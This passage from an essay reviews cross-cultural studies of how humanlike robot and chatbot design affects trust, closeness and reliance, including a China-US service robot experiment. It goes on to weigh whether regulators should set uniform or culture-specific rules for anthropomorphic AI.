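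The closest comparison that used a robot is *How Human-like Behavior of Service Robot Affects Social Distance* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022). It showed 219 people in China and 180 in the United States a video, about half a minute long, of a service robot answering questions. In one version the robot nodded, moved its hands and expressed strong emotions, while in the other it stayed still and spoke plainly. People in both countries rated the livelier robot as more humanlike, by 0.72 points out of 7 in China and 0.60 in the United States.

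The robot also seemed warmer and more competent in both countries, and people who rated it higher on these qualities felt closer to it. Chinese participants anthropomorphised the robot more overall, found it warmer and felt closer to it, but did not find it more competent. Although the national averages differed, the links between the ratings were similar. Li and colleagues analysed each country separately, so the links may still differ in strength. They also measured closeness rather than trust.

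Together, these experiments provide no good evidence that seeing a mind in a machine affects trust more in one country than in another. But they could easily have missed a moderate difference, and none of them varied how much mind people attributed to the machine while keeping everything else about it constant.

### Norms and physical robots

Nationality is only a rough stand-in for the habits and beliefs that might affect reliance. Among the East Asian students in Folk and colleagues' first survey, those born outside Canada expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot a quarter of a standard deviation more than those born there. Students with the same ancestry at the same university can therefore differ depending on where they grew up.

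Norms about giving and taking advice may affect overreliance more than beliefs about spirits do. If the woman with the pill box grew up believing that it is rude to contradict someone who is trying to help, she might accept the robot's answer for that reason, whatever she thinks of its mind. A neighbour whose family often argues might tell the robot it is wrong and check the box. If the norm against contradicting helpers were more common in one country, researchers would find more reliance there and could easily mistake it for an effect of animism.

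Researchers can measure norms about hierarchy. Spatola and colleagues asked participants whether people in higher positions should make decisions without consulting those below them, but used the answers only to adjust their other results. A study of reliance could test whether people who agree are more likely to follow a robot's wrong advice, and whether this explains any difference in reliance between countries.

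Average trust can also differ for reasons unrelated to mind attribution. Diana and colleagues cite research in which Japanese participants trusted a robot less than German participants did, although both groups attributed similar agency to it. In the equation above, the constant could differ between the two countries while *b* stays the same. Making a robot seem more intelligent would then raise trust as much in Japan as in Germany, even if average trust was lower in Japan.

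Cross-cultural experiments with physical robots have measured behavior as well as attitudes. *When in Rome* (Wang, Rau and colleagues, 2010) examined how far people changed their decisions on a robot's recommendation, and how this depended on their cultural background and the cultural context. The experiments on robot authority measured obedience, and some participants came from a culture with a strict chain of command. None of these experiments used a robot that could converse freely through a language model, as a home humanoid now can.

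The number of participants required is a serious obstacle to a good test. For example, researchers might want to know whether a humanlike body raises reliance more in Japan than in Germany. To reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the effects in the two countries, they would need nearly 800 people with each type of robot in each country, or more than 3,000 in total. An online experiment can recruit that many in a few days, but a laboratory with two robots and half-hour sessions would need months. The laboratory would also need robots that speak German and Japanese equally well. If they hesitated or misheard more often in one language, any difference between the countries could be due to software rather than culture.

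### The argument over uniform rules

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues argue from their results that the risk of humanlike design depends on who uses a system and for what, so rules should take account of culture and context. Much of the debate about AI ethics instead assumes that such design is risky in itself, which would justify restricting it everywhere. In everyday conversations, humanlike features did not increase trust on average, and 76% of participants in the paper's first study wanted a more humanlike chatbot. A blanket restriction would take away something many people like, on the basis of research done largely with Westerners.

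Three of the four researchers work for Google, which sells conversational AI, and the fourth did the work there. They say the company had no part in the study's design or analysis. Google would still benefit from looser rules, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but not to reject it.

The argument convincingly counters the claim that a humanlike manner always makes people trust a machine too much, but it is less convincing as a case for different rules in different countries. A regulator in Brazil would have to act on comparisons of about 100 people per version, which the researchers call exploratory. The conversations were also about subjects like food. The researchers acknowledge that people may respond differently when they want medical advice or emotional support, and that voices or bodies may have stronger effects than text. An owner would use a home robot under those conditions.

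A uniform rule can also be justified when the effect it addresses varies. Building codes require handrails in every house, even though most people never fall down the stairs, because handrails cost little and the people who need them are hard to identify in advance. A ban on robots claiming to have feelings could be justified in the same way if it protected a susceptible minority and had little downside for everyone else. Susceptible people live in every country, and a rule based on national averages would miss those in countries where the average effect was zero.

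However, a uniform rule that requires impersonal speech may take away a substantial benefit from lonely users who enjoy a warm, informal assistant. Uniformity is therefore easier to justify for a narrow rule about false claims than for a broad rule about friendliness.

Humanlike design could also harm privacy. On average across the six countries, the humanlike chatbot led people to write more. Longer messages about food are harmless, but a home robot that encouraged longer conversations could collect more information about its owner's health and family, even if she trusted it no more than before. A regulator concerned about privacy could therefore use the same experiment to support a general rule.

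A manufacturer that learns which manner makes Brazilians see a chatbot as a friend could use that finding to make its product more helpful in Brazil, or to keep people there talking to it for longer. A rule that only requires companies to be "culturally appropriate" would allow both.

Regulators could instead set the same safety standard everywhere and let manufacturers choose the robot's appearance and manner. For example, in each country where a company sells a robot, they could require the company to show that most owners notice when the robot makes a deliberate, harmless mistake. The company could then use whatever voice, face and degree of politeness passed the test there.
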